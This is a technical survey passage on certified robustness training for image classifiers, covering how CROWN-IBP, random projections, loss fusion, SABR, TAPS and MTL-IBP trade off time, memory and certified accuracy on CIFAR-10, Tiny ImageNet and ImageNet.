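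With ten classes, the nine rows could in theory make CROWN-IBP up to nine times slower than IBP, but Zhang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.5 to 3.5 times. They used the backward pass only during the ramp, and its larger matrix products made better use of the graphics card. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, training on four cards took about 11 hours with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP. They reported no experiments on datasets with more than ten classes.

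CROWN-IBP is efficient partly because it starts at the classifier's last layer, which is small and fully connected. It can carry the rows of that layer's weight matrix back through each convolution with a transposed convolution, a standard operation. When CROWN starts from a hidden convolutional layer, it must multiply two convolutional layers into a single matrix, and graphics cards have no fast operation for that.

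### Memory

Memory is a harder limit than time, because a program that runs out of memory can't finish a single step. For each image, an ordinary pass stores one number per neuron, while the backward linear pass stores one per neuron for every class, because its matrix has a row for each class and each row has an entry for every neuron in the layer.

Consider a convolutional layer with 64 channels that keeps the full 64×64 resolution of a Tiny ImageNet image. It has 64 · 64 · 64 = 262,144 activations, and each 32-bit number takes 4 bytes. For one bound at this one layer, the coefficients take

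K · 262,144 · 4 bytes

| Stored numbers | One image | Batch of 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 1.05 MB | 105 MB |
| Coefficients, K = 10 | 10.5 MB | 1.05 GB |
| Coefficients, K = 200 | 210 MB | 21 GB |
| Coefficients, K = 1,000 | 1.05 GB | 105 GB |

Zhang and colleagues ran their timings on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory each. With 200 classes and a batch of 100 images, the coefficients of a single layer would fill nearly two of these cards. This estimate leaves out the network's weights and all other stored values. A verifier can discard each matrix once it has computed the next, but training has to keep intermediate results at every layer to compute gradients. Xu and colleagues later found that this kind of training ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet with every architecture they tried, which agrees with the estimate.

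Smaller batches would reduce memory proportionally, but not the arithmetic per image. With 1,000 classes, ten such layers would still need about 10 GB for a single image.

### Random projections

Before CROWN-IBP, researchers had concentrated on reducing the factor N. Wong and Kolter's method used backward linear bounds at every layer, so in the worst case its computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and colleagues made this growth linear by using random numbers to estimate the part of the bound that took the most computation.

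Because both lines of an unstable ReLU have the same slope in this method, the coefficients that link a hidden layer to the pixels are the rows of a single product, such as

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. For each neuron, the bound needs the sum of the absolute values in one row of A. Computing the whole matrix takes a separate pass for each neuron, but there is a way to estimate the sums without it.

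Let R be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. For any row a, the product a·R is also Cauchy, scaled by |a₁| + |a₂| + … . Half of all standard Cauchy values lie between −1 and 1, so the median of |a·R| is exactly the sum that the bound needs. The program can compute AR from right to left, multiplying R first by W₁, then by D₁, and so on. A single pass gives one random sample for every neuron in the layer, however many there are. In most experiments, Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors and took the median of the 50 results for each neuron. The intercepts of the unstable ReLUs need similar sums, so each ReLU layer adds its own set of random vectors.

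In a test on one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while random projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. On MNIST, ten random vectors were enough to match the test error of exact training, and each epoch took less than a minute and used under 700 MB of memory.

A median of 50 samples only estimates the bound, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are unaffected because Wong and colleagues computed the exact bounds after training, when nothing had to be stored for gradients. For networks too large even for that, they derived a bound that holds with high probability.

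The largest network they trained this way had 107,496 hidden units and took 28 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 53.89%, almost the same as CROWN-IBP achieved a year later. At 8/255, it reached only 21.78%, compared with 33.06% for CROWN-IBP. Training with random projections was also still slower than training with intervals. Zhang and colleagues measured training times on one medium-sized CIFAR-10 network of 23 minutes for IBP, 69 minutes for CROWN-IBP and about 14 hours for the linear method with 50 projections. They mention another speed-up from the same period, dynamic mixed training, but consider training on linear bounds slow even with these improvements.

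Wong and colleagues kept a separate problem for each wrong class, so the factor K remained. With ten classes, removing the nine backward vectors would have saved little computation, since each layer used 50 random ones. The group acknowledged in a footnote the irony of putting "scaling" in the title of a paper that stopped at CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues remarked that random projections could also speed up the backward pass of CROWN-IBP, but they reported no experiments on this.

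### Which cost belonged to linear bounds

After CROWN-IBP, the number of hidden neurons no longer prevented the use of linear bounds in training, but the number of classes did. The backward pass caused this problem, since training with IBP alone did not have it.

In 2020 Xu and colleagues removed the factor K from training, even for linear bounds. Training uses the K − 1 margin bounds only to compute the loss, so they bounded the loss directly. A verifier that needs a separate bound on each margin after training must still compute one for every wrong class.

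Making linear bounds faster to compute would not remove the other effects of a large K. The 2018 ImageNet network avoided the computation of the backward pass altogether and still certified only 6.13% of the test images. The CIFAR-10 results gave some reason to hope that linear bounds would raise that figure, since the gain was largest at the smallest radius and the usual radius on ImageNet is smaller still. But CIFAR-10 requires proving only nine margins per image, and nobody had yet tested whether the gain would carry over to the 199 margins of Tiny ImageNet or the 999 of ImageNet.

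## Loss fusion on Tiny ImageNet

Xu and colleagues removed the factor K from training with a technique called loss fusion. It treats the loss, a single number per image, as the network's output and bounds it in one backward pass. They used it to train networks on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, and as far as they knew, they were the first to train with linear bounds on these datasets.

### From K − 1 rows to one

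The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of a sum:

L = log S, with S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ) over all wrong classes i

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the largest loss in the box is the logarithm of the largest S, and an upper bound on S is enough. S is not a linear function of the margins, but each exponential curves upward, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it. If the margin mᵢ is known to lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

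exp(−mᵢ) ≤ cᵢ − gᵢmᵢ

where gᵢ = (exp(−lᵢ) − exp(−uᵢ))/(uᵢ − lᵢ) and cᵢ = exp(−lᵢ) + gᵢlᵢ. This is the same kind of chord as the upper line of an unstable ReLU. Adding up the chords gives

S ≤ 1 + Σcᵢ − Σgᵢmᵢ(x)

The right-hand side contains all K − 1 margins, but only in one weighted sum. Each margin is linear in the last hidden layer h, so the weighted sum is too, with the single row of coefficients Σgᵢ(wₜ − wᵢ). For each training image, the program then works as follows:

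1. Intervals pass forward through the network and give bounds on every hidden neuron and every margin.
2. The interval for each margin determines its chord, and so its weight gᵢ.
3. The program adds the weighted rows of the last layer into one row.
4. This row passes backward to the pixels as in CROWN.
5. The worst corner of the box gives a number that S cannot exceed, and its logarithm is the training loss.

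Step 3, the fusion, multiplies a vector of K weights by the last weight matrix, which takes about as much work as the last layer does in any forward pass. After that, the program keeps one coefficient per neuron instead of the K that CROWN-IBP keeps. Computation falls from O(K·r) to O(r), the same order as an ordinary pass or an interval pass, and memory use falls in the same way. For the convolutional layer with 262,144 activations considered earlier, the coefficients for 100 images and 200 classes would take 21 GB without fusion and 105 MB with it.

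Ordinary training saves computation in the same way, because backpropagation differentiates the loss, a single number, rather than computing a separate gradient for each of the 1,000 logits.

The method was also easy to add to Xu and colleagues' program. Earlier implementations of linear bounds required someone to derive the backward pass by hand for each type of network. Their program instead treats the network as a graph of elementary operations, each with its own rule for passing coefficients backward, much as automatic differentiation software does. Where one value feeds into two later operations, as in a residual network, the program adds the coefficients from both before going further back. The exponential and the sum in the loss are two more operations at the end of the graph.

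### Adding before bounding

Fusion can also make the bound tighter. Take an image with two wrong classes, whose margins depend on a single number x between −0.5 and 0.5:

m₁ = 1 + x, m₂ = 1 − x

Each margin has a minimum of 0.5. Bounding them separately and putting both minima into the loss gives log(1 + 2e^−0.5) = 0.794. But m₁ reaches its minimum at x = −0.5 and m₂ at x = 0.5, so no input produces both minima.

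For the fused bound, both margins lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the chord is exp(−m) ≤ 0.798 − 0.383m. The sum is then

S ≤ 1 + 2·0.798 − 0.383(1 + x) − 0.383(1 − x) = 1.830

The x cancels, and the bound on the loss is log 1.830 = 0.604. This bound is exact because the loss takes this value at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Merging the last layer with the margins, as Gowal and colleagues had done, worked for the same reason. Both methods add quantities that depend on the same input before bounding them, so opposite effects can cancel.

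### The theorem and its conditions

Xu and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. Write S̄ for the fused upper bound on S, and m̲ᵢ for a lower bound on each margin. Then

largest loss in the box ≤ log S̄ ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ))

The first inequality says that the fused loss is a valid bound, and the second that it is no looser than the loss computed from separate margin bounds. (In the main text of the preprint, the middle term appears as a lower bound on S. That is a slip, since a lower bound on S could not limit the loss. The proof in the appendix uses the upper bound, and so does the published version.)

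The proof compares two upper bounds on exp(−m) over the interval from l to u. The separate method uses the constant exp(−l), the curve's highest value on the interval. The fused method uses the chord, which equals exp(−l) at the left end and is lower everywhere else.

The fused bound is valid without special assumptions, but the second inequality holds only if both methods start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons and on the margins. Xu and colleagues point out in a remark after the proof that these starting bounds differ in practice. CROWN-IBP computes its margin bounds with linear functions, one row per class. Loss fusion is designed to avoid those rows, so it has to construct its chords from the looser interval bounds on the margins.

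The two-layer network from the first section shows how much this can matter. Its interval bounds place m₂ between −1 and 6 and m₃ between 2 and 9. The chords give

S ≤ 3.504 − 0.388m₂ − 0.019m₃ = 3.097 − 0.407h₁ + 0.369h₂

The coefficient of h₂ is positive and the program is computing an upper bound, so it uses the upper line, h₂ ≤ 0.75z₂ + 0.75. In terms of the pixels, the bound is 3.373 − 0.131x₁ − 0.684x₂, which reaches its maximum of about 3.24 at the input (1, 0).

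| Bound on the loss | Rows in the backward pass | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss in the box | – | 0.349 |
| Fused, chords from linear margin bounds | 1, after separate rows for each margin | 0.501 |
| Separate linear bounds (CROWN-IBP) | 2 | 0.505 |
| Fused, chords from interval margin bounds | 1 | 1.176 |
| Intervals alone | 0 | 1.349 |

Given the same margin bounds as CROWN-IBP, the fused bound is slightly tighter, as the theorem guarantees. But with the interval bounds available in practice, it recovers only a fifth of the difference between CROWN-IBP and intervals, because the interval for m₂ is wide. The chord from −1 to 6 lies far above the exponential between those endpoints. At m₂ = 0.5, the chord is at 2.14 and the exponential is at only 0.61.

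The theorem also requires the linear bounds further back in the network to be no looser than the margin bounds used to draw the chords. CROWN's usual lower line can break this condition. Suppose there is only one wrong class and its margin is m = h₂, with z₂ between −1 and 3 as before. Interval bounds place m between 0 and 3, which gives a loss of log 2 = 0.693. CROWN uses the lower line h₂ ≥ z₂, which allows m to fall to −1, where the chord is higher than exp(0). The fused loss is then 0.840, above the interval loss. With a lower line of slope 0, the fused loss never exceeds the interval loss. Xu and colleagues mention this line as an option for training ReLU networks with loss fusion.

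### Time and memory

Xu and colleagues measured training time and memory use on four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti cards with 44 GB of memory in total. They compared a plain seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7) with three larger networks that have shortcuts or parallel branches: DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt. On Tiny ImageNet with batches of 100 images, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion ran out of memory on all four networks. The table shows the time per epoch and memory use for the methods that fit in memory, with multiples relative to ordinary training.

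| Network | Ordinary | IBP | Linear bounds with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, time | 57 s | 112 s (2.0×) | 163 s (2.9×) |
| CNN-7, memory | 4.2 GB | 7.1 GB (1.7×) | 10.6 GB (2.5×) |
| DenseNet, time | 135 s | 319 s (2.4×) | 514 s (3.8×) |
| DenseNet, memory | 8.6 GB | 20.6 GB (2.4×) | 34.8 GB (4.1×) |
| WideResNet, time | 133 s | 408 s (3.1×) | 636 s (4.8×) |
| WideResNet, memory | 10.9 GB | 24.1 GB (2.2×) | 39.1 GB (3.6×) |
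| ResNeXt, time | 93 s | 191 s (2.1×) | 338 s (3.6×) |
| ResNeXt, memory | 4.3 GB | 7.1 GB (1.6×) | 11.7 GB (2.7×) |

Training with fused linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as training with intervals. Relative training times were about the same on CIFAR-10, as expected if the number of classes no longer matters. Compared with ordinary training, fused training took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. For the CNN-7, this multiple was 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

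Loss fusion saved memory even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. With batches of 256, the unfused method ran out of memory on the DenseNet and the WideResNet. On the other two models, fusion cut memory use from 20.5 GB to 10.3 GB (CNN-7) and from 43.7 GB to 18.6 GB (ResNeXt).

A second set of timings used the largest batch each method could fit in memory. Without fusion, the DenseNet and the WideResNet did not fit on the GPUs for Tiny ImageNet even with one image per GPU. The CNN-7 and the ResNeXt fit with 12 images per batch. One epoch of the CNN-7 then took 4,344 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for fused training with 600 images per batch and 22 seconds for ordinary training with 3,600. Training needs linear bounds only while ε is rising, which took 400 epochs in these experiments. For the CNN-7, those epochs would take 20 days without fusion and 11 hours with it.

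The speed-up is 44 times for the CNN-7 and 47 times for the ResNeXt. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues claim that training efficiency improves by two orders of magnitude, but the documentation of auto_LiRPA, the open-source library that came out of this work, gives a factor of about 50. The documentation describes fusion as essential for training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. With few classes, fusion is more of a convenience, and CTRAIN, another library for certified training, turns it off by default in its CROWN-IBP loss.

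### About one point of certified accuracy

To compare accuracy, Xu and colleagues trained each network twice under the same settings, once with intervals alone and once with fused linear bounds. On Tiny ImageNet, training began with 100 ordinary epochs. Over the next 400, ε rose exponentially and then linearly to 10% above the test radius of 1/255, while the weight β of the linear bounds fell from 1 to 0. The last 300 of the 800 epochs used intervals alone. At the speeds in the table, a full run of the WideResNet would take about four and a half days.

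The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | IBP | 21.46% | 18.95% | 12.04% |
| CNN-7 | Fused | 21.58% | 19.04% | 12.69% |
| DenseNet | IBP | 21.60% | 19.68% | 13.13% |
| DenseNet | Fused | 22.04% | 19.48% | 14.56% |
| WideResNet | IBP | 26.46% | 20.60% | 14.85% |
| WideResNet | Fused | 27.82% | 20.52% | 15.86% |
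| ResNeXt | IBP | 21.06% | 19.83% | 12.30% |
| ResNeXt | Fused | 21.42% | 20.20% | 13.05% |

The best network, the fused WideResNet, has a verified error of 84.14%, compared with 85.15% for the same architecture trained with IBP. Removing the factor K made linear bounds usable on this dataset, but across the four architectures they improved certified accuracy by 0.65 to 1.43 percentage points over IBP, which never had that factor.

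Choosing a different architecture made a bigger difference. With IBP alone, going from the CNN-7 to the WideResNet raised certified accuracy by 2.8 points.

The gain is small but appears in all four pairs, so it is probably real. It is less clear that the fused networks are more robust. Their accuracy under PGD differs from the IBP networks' by less than 0.4 points, and it is lower for two of the four. The improvement was mostly in the share of images that intervals could certify, with a small gain in standard accuracy.

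On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same comparison gave gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points. The best of these networks had a verified error of 66.62%, slightly better than the 66.94% that Zhang and colleagues had reached with a full set of rows on a different network. Fusing the loss does not seem to have reduced accuracy there, despite the looser chords. The gain in points was smaller on Tiny ImageNet partly because IBP's certified accuracy was lower to begin with. As a percentage of IBP's certified accuracy, the gain was 7% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 11% on Tiny ImageNet.

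For downscaled ImageNet, Xu and colleagues trained only a WideResNet, and compared it with the figures from the 2018 interval network.

| Training on downscaled ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |
| Fused linear bounds (2020) | 16.23% | 10.26% | 8.73% |

The verified error was 91.27%, which is 2.6 points lower than the earlier result. This comparison is less controlled than the one on Tiny ImageNet, because the two groups trained for different numbers of epochs with different batch sizes and schedules, and nobody reran the interval method under the new settings. Part of the gain may therefore come from these differences rather than from linear bounds.

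The main limit on the ImageNet result was the standard accuracy of 16%, which hardly changed between the 2018 and 2020 networks, rather than the 999 margins. The share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 38% for the 2018 network to 54% for the 2020 network, close to the 57% for the Tiny ImageNet WideResNet, which has only 199 margins. Xu and colleagues computed the final certificates for the 2020 network and the WideResNet with intervals, the same method used for the 2018 network.

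Shi and colleagues found that fused training also tends to require more epochs than plain IBP and sometimes gives worse results on short schedules. They considered turning fusion off, but the method would then have required too much computation to scale.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In the experiments above, the linear bounds were no longer in use once ε reached its full value, and from then on both networks in each pair minimised the same interval loss. The linear bounds could therefore affect only where that last phase started, which may have limited the gain. Keeping them to the end of training might not increase it, however. Zhang and colleagues chose this schedule deliberately, and later work found that training on tight bounds throughout usually does worse than training on intervals.

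Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five kinds of bound on small networks, using the same kind for training and for the final certificate. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. In the table, "CROWN-IBP throughout" means β stays at 1. DeepZ bounds each ReLU with the same lines as the method of Wong and Kolter, and hBox is a hybrid that treats stable ReLUs exactly and unstable ones as intervals.

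| Bounds | Tightness | Certified, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Certified, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP, which has the loosest bounds, produced the best networks on both datasets. Tighter methods sometimes did better elsewhere, such as with a dense network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%, but none beat IBP consistently.

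This is odd, because if one bound is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies with the same weights. The best possible network for the tighter bound is therefore at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues prove this, and it applies to hBox and IBP. Since hBox still did worse, gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights. They propose two reasons for this failure.

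One problem is that the loss can jump when the weights change slightly. In their smallest example, an input x between −1 and 1 goes through one ReLU, and the network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN chooses its lower line by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input range, w − 1 and w + 1. For w ≤ 0 it picks slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 1. For w just above 0 it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the loss on the other side, so an optimiser can cross the jump and fail to get back. A large network has a possible jump at every ReLU.

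Fixing the slope at 0, as is done with loss fusion, removes this jump but leaves another. The difference between two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x + w) is always zero, but while the ReLUs are unstable, its lower bound is −(1 + w), because the bound uses the lower line for one neuron and the upper line for the other. This bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1, where both ReLUs become stable.

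The other reason is the curvature of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and studied the output bounds as functions of δ. For IBP, these functions are piecewise linear. For linear bounds, they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) of a ReLU's upper line depends on the weights, and each further layer multiplies such ratios together. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, their worst-case formula gives a maximum degree of 60,000 for CROWN or DeepZ and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. Real networks will not reach these degrees, but functions of this kind have many local optima in which gradient descent can get stuck. DeepZ has no jumps, so of the two problems, only curvature can explain its poor results.

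The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so we can't separate these causes from the table alone. A further experiment comes closer by comparing two deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. The other widened the intervals by varying amounts, never more than ω, which jumped as the weights changed. The version with jumps was strictly tighter. At ω = 2, fixed widening gave 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. With a few jumps the figure rose to 78.3%, so tightness did help, but with very many jumps it fell to 11.3%, which is what a network that always gives the same answer would score.

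They also tried to improve the tighter bounds by changing the lines that bound each ReLU to remove jumps or reduce curvature. None of the modified bounds beat IBP, because improving one property usually made another worse. All of these experiments used datasets with ten classes, so they don't show whether the problem gets worse with 200 classes.

Changing the optimisation may work better than changing the bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps in the loss. With this smoothing, training with tight bounds outperformed the leading methods of the time in many settings when all used the same architecture. One of the paper's two algorithms does not need the gradient of the bound, but it takes far more computation than the other.

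The schedule that Xu and colleagues took from CROWN-IBP, which mixes linear and interval bounds, was a sensible compromise. Jovanović and colleagues confirm that this kind of mixing can often do better than IBP, even though linear bounds alone do worse.

### A small loss is not the same as a certificate

Since the fused loss is a guaranteed upper bound, it can sometimes certify an image by itself. If the bound is below log 2, then S is below 2 everywhere in the box, and the exponentials of the negated margins add up to less than 1. Each exponential is then less than 1, so one backward row is enough to prove that all K − 1 margins are positive.

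With many classes, this test is much too strict. The probability that the network assigns to the true class is 1/S, so a loss below log 2 means a probability above one half. A certificate only requires the true class to come first, which with 200 classes can happen at a probability barely above 0.5%. If all the margins are equal to m, the loss is log(1 + (K − 1)e^−m), and it falls below log 2 only when

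m > ln(K − 1)

| Classes | Equal margin needed for a loss below log 2 | Loss when every margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.46 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 4.31 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.91 |

If an image's true class has a proved margin of 1 over each of the 199 wrong classes, the image is comfortably certified, but its loss is 4.31, more than six times log 2. The true class then has a probability of only 1.3%, and each wrong class has about 0.5%. Real margins are unequal, and the loss can fall below log 2 more easily when only a few wrong classes come close. Still, a Tiny ImageNet classifier that labels 28% of clean images correctly will seldom be confident enough to keep the loss below log 2 throughout the perturbation box.

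The slack in the chords loosens the bound further, because it adds up over K − 1 terms. This does limited harm in training, where the loss has to fall as the network improves but its exact level matters less. The exact level matters more for certification, which depends on whether the bound is above or below a threshold.

The final check must therefore bound each margin separately. Xu and colleagues limited the computation by using interval bounds. Backward linear bounds would again need 199 rows per image on Tiny ImageNet and 999 on ImageNet, though only once per test image.

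## Mixed losses: SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet

Loss fusion let researchers train with linear bounds on 200 classes, but the best network it produced on Tiny ImageNet labelled only 27.82% of clean images correctly, which capped its certified accuracy. In 2021, researchers found a way to train with intervals in far fewer epochs. Over the next two years, they stopped requiring the training loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. By 2023, a plain seven-layer network had reached 38.6% standard accuracy and 26.4% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

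### What a bound over the whole box costs

Training on interval bounds over the whole perturbation box favours networks whose intervals are nearly exact, and few networks have this property. Exact intervals require all paths from an input to an output to have the same sign, and Mao and colleagues show how little freedom this leaves. In a two-layer network without ReLUs that has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output signs can be chosen freely, and these determine the rest. For d = 100, that is 199 of 10,000 signs.

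They also measured tightness (the true output range divided by the IBP range) in ReLU networks. To do this, they fixed which neurons are active at a given image, which makes the network linear near that image. IBP training raised this local tightness almost to 1, while training without interval bounds barely changed it. Methods that combine intervals with attacks fell in between, and their tightness depended on the size of the box they propagated and the weight of the interval loss. These combined methods had the best certified accuracy, so high tightness is not necessary for robustness, although it is necessary for proving robustness with intervals alone.

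In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured the conflict with standard accuracy more directly, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They compared the gradients of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both gradients point in the same direction. IBP training also left fewer ReLUs active, 26.2% on a typical image compared with 36.5% after adversarial training.

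A wider network has more neurons left after this pruning. Mao and colleagues found that extra width, unlike extra depth, raised the certified accuracy of the leading methods, even though a wider network starts training with looser intervals. They also proved that a linear layer that compresses its input into fewer dimensions makes any box approximation imprecise, so a narrow network can't have tight bounds however long it trains.

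*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists results from Mao and colleagues for networks of twice the usual width. On Tiny ImageNet, the wide IBP network had a certified accuracy of 19.92%, about 2 points above the best earlier IBP result, though part of the gain may come from a stronger verifier. Its standard accuracy was slightly lower than in the earlier result, at 25.40%, so the extra width did not remove the ceiling on standard accuracy.

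### Shorter training with intervals

The later methods all build on a set of improvements to IBP training by Shi and colleagues. Instead of shrinking exploded intervals over a long ramp, they chose initial weights that keep the intervals from growing. The expected growth factor per layer is (n/2)·E|W|, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, E|W| is √(2/π)·σ, so the factor is exactly 1 when

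σ = √(2π)/n

For a convolution with n = 576, these weights are about a tenth of the usual 1/√n. Weights this small would also make ordinary activations shrink from layer to layer.

Batch normalisation counteracts this by rescaling each layer's values to a standard mean and spread. Shi and colleagues added it after every convolutional and fully connected layer, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or none. IBP training also tends to produce dead neurons, because a ReLU whose input is negative over the whole box outputs exactly zero, which gives the tightest possible interval. Batch normalisation keeps more neurons in use by moving the centres of the intervals back towards zero.

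The remaining change adds two penalties to the loss while ε rises. One applies when the average interval in a layer becomes much wider than at the input. The other applies when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance.

Shi and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet for 80 epochs instead of the 800 that Xu and colleagues had used, and ramped up ε over 20 epochs instead of 400. They reached a certified accuracy of 17.64%, compared with 15.86% for Xu and colleagues' best network. On CIFAR-10, they shortened the schedule from 2,000 epochs to 160. They estimate that, for the same architecture, their method reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of 20 to 60.

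Shi and colleagues' version had lower standard and verified errors than ordinary IBP and CROWN-IBP even when all methods used batch normalisation and the same short schedules, so batch normalisation alone does not explain the difference. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, notes that all the later IBP-based methods it covers use Shi and colleagues' techniques. But their loss was still an upper bound over the whole box, and standard accuracy on Tiny ImageNet stayed near 26%.

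### SABR: a small box around an attacked point

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), by Müller and colleagues, applies interval bounds to only a small part of the perturbation box. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets its size. For each training image x₀, the method works as follows:

1. A PGD attack searches the full box for a point x* with a high loss.
2. The program moves x* inward, if necessary, to the nearest point x′ at which a box of radius λε fits inside the full one.
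3. Intervals pass through the network from this small box, and give a lower bound m̲ᵢ on each margin within it.
4. The training loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ)).

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

Shrinking the box reduces the output intervals more than proportionally. Take a neuron whose input interval is centred at −1. If the half-width is 0.8, the whole interval is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. If the half-width is 2, the input runs from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. Such a neuron adds no width until the box is large enough for its input interval to extend above 0. Müller and colleagues prove that, when negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly with the input width. The effect compounds over the layers, and in their measurements the growth looked exponential.

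SABR's certified accuracy depends heavily on the position of the small box. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, SABR with λ = 0.05 had a certified accuracy of 61.0%. This fell to 27.4% with the small box centred on the clean image and 28.3% with a random position. Choosing the position with a single-step attack gave 58.2%. Replacing the interval bounds with CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds lowered certified accuracy to 56.7%, in line with the earlier finding that training with tighter bounds can give worse results.

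SABR networks fit clean data better than IBP networks because the loss constrains them less. The gradients of the SABR and clean losses had a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for IBP, and the share of active ReLUs was almost the same as after adversarial training. But only 3.67% of the ReLUs were unstable over the full box, compared with 65.5% after adversarial training, so a verifier had far fewer unstable ReLUs to handle.

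### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

SABR still passes its small box through every layer, and the intervals keep growing with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, stop the intervals partway. Their method, TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks), cuts the network into two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier:

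1. Intervals pass from the full perturbation box through the feature extractor, and give a box of possible feature values.
2. For each wrong class i, a separate PGD attack searches this box for the features that make the margin over class i smallest after the classifier. Call the smallest margin found m̂ᵢ.
3. The TAPS loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−m̂ᵢ)).

TAPS uses intervals that overestimate the range of features the first layers can produce, and attacks that underestimate the worst loss within that range, so the two errors partly cancel. On a small MNIST network, where an exact solver could compute the true worst-case margins, TAPS estimated them much more accurately than IBP, PGD or SABR.

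Training both parts together requires a gradient from the attack back to the interval bounds. Suppose that the attack chose the value ẑ for one feature, whose interval runs from l to u. If ẑ lies at the lower end, moving l moves ẑ with it, so the gradient of ẑ with respect to l should be 1. If ẑ is far from that end, it should be 0. Mao and colleagues interpolate between these cases with

max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l)/(c(u − l))), with c = 0.5

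and use the mirror image for u. An earlier method, COLT, also attacked hidden layers but had no such link. It had to train the network in stages, and a four-layer network took almost two days.

Separate attacks are used because a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassified point. The point with the highest loss may have several small but positive margins, while another point with a lower loss has one negative margin and is misclassified. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, separate attacks gave slightly higher certified accuracy than a single attack when the classifier part had three ReLU layers (93.03% against 92.91%). With only one ReLU layer, training with a single attack collapsed.

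The TAPS loss by itself does not make a network easy to verify. On MNIST, a network trained with it alone had 98.5% standard accuracy, but the verifier took 817 seconds per image on average and certified only 17.5% of the images it finished within a two-day limit. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. The product is small if either factor is, so an image that intervals can already certify adds little to the loss. They also weight the gradient towards the TAPS part. With their standard weights, the certified accuracy was 93.62% and verification took 6.9 seconds per image.

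STAPS combines SABR and TAPS. It starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one, passes intervals through the feature extractor and then attacks the classifier as in TAPS.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted average of two losses

De Palma and colleagues showed that a much simpler loss works at least as well. MTL-IBP (MTL for multi-task learning) computes the adversarial loss and the IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average:

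L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv

Here α is the weight of the interval loss, no longer the slope of a line below a ReLU. For each image, the program runs an attack and computes the ordinary cross-entropy at the attacked point. It then passes intervals from the full box through the network to compute the interval loss, and takes a weighted sum of the two losses.

Gowal and colleagues used almost the same formula in 2018, but with the clean image instead of the attacked one, and they raised the weight of the IBP loss to 1/2 or 1 during training. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant throughout training and tune it for each dataset, choosing α = 0.01 for Tiny ImageNet. This weight matters more than it appears to, because interval losses on such a network are very large.

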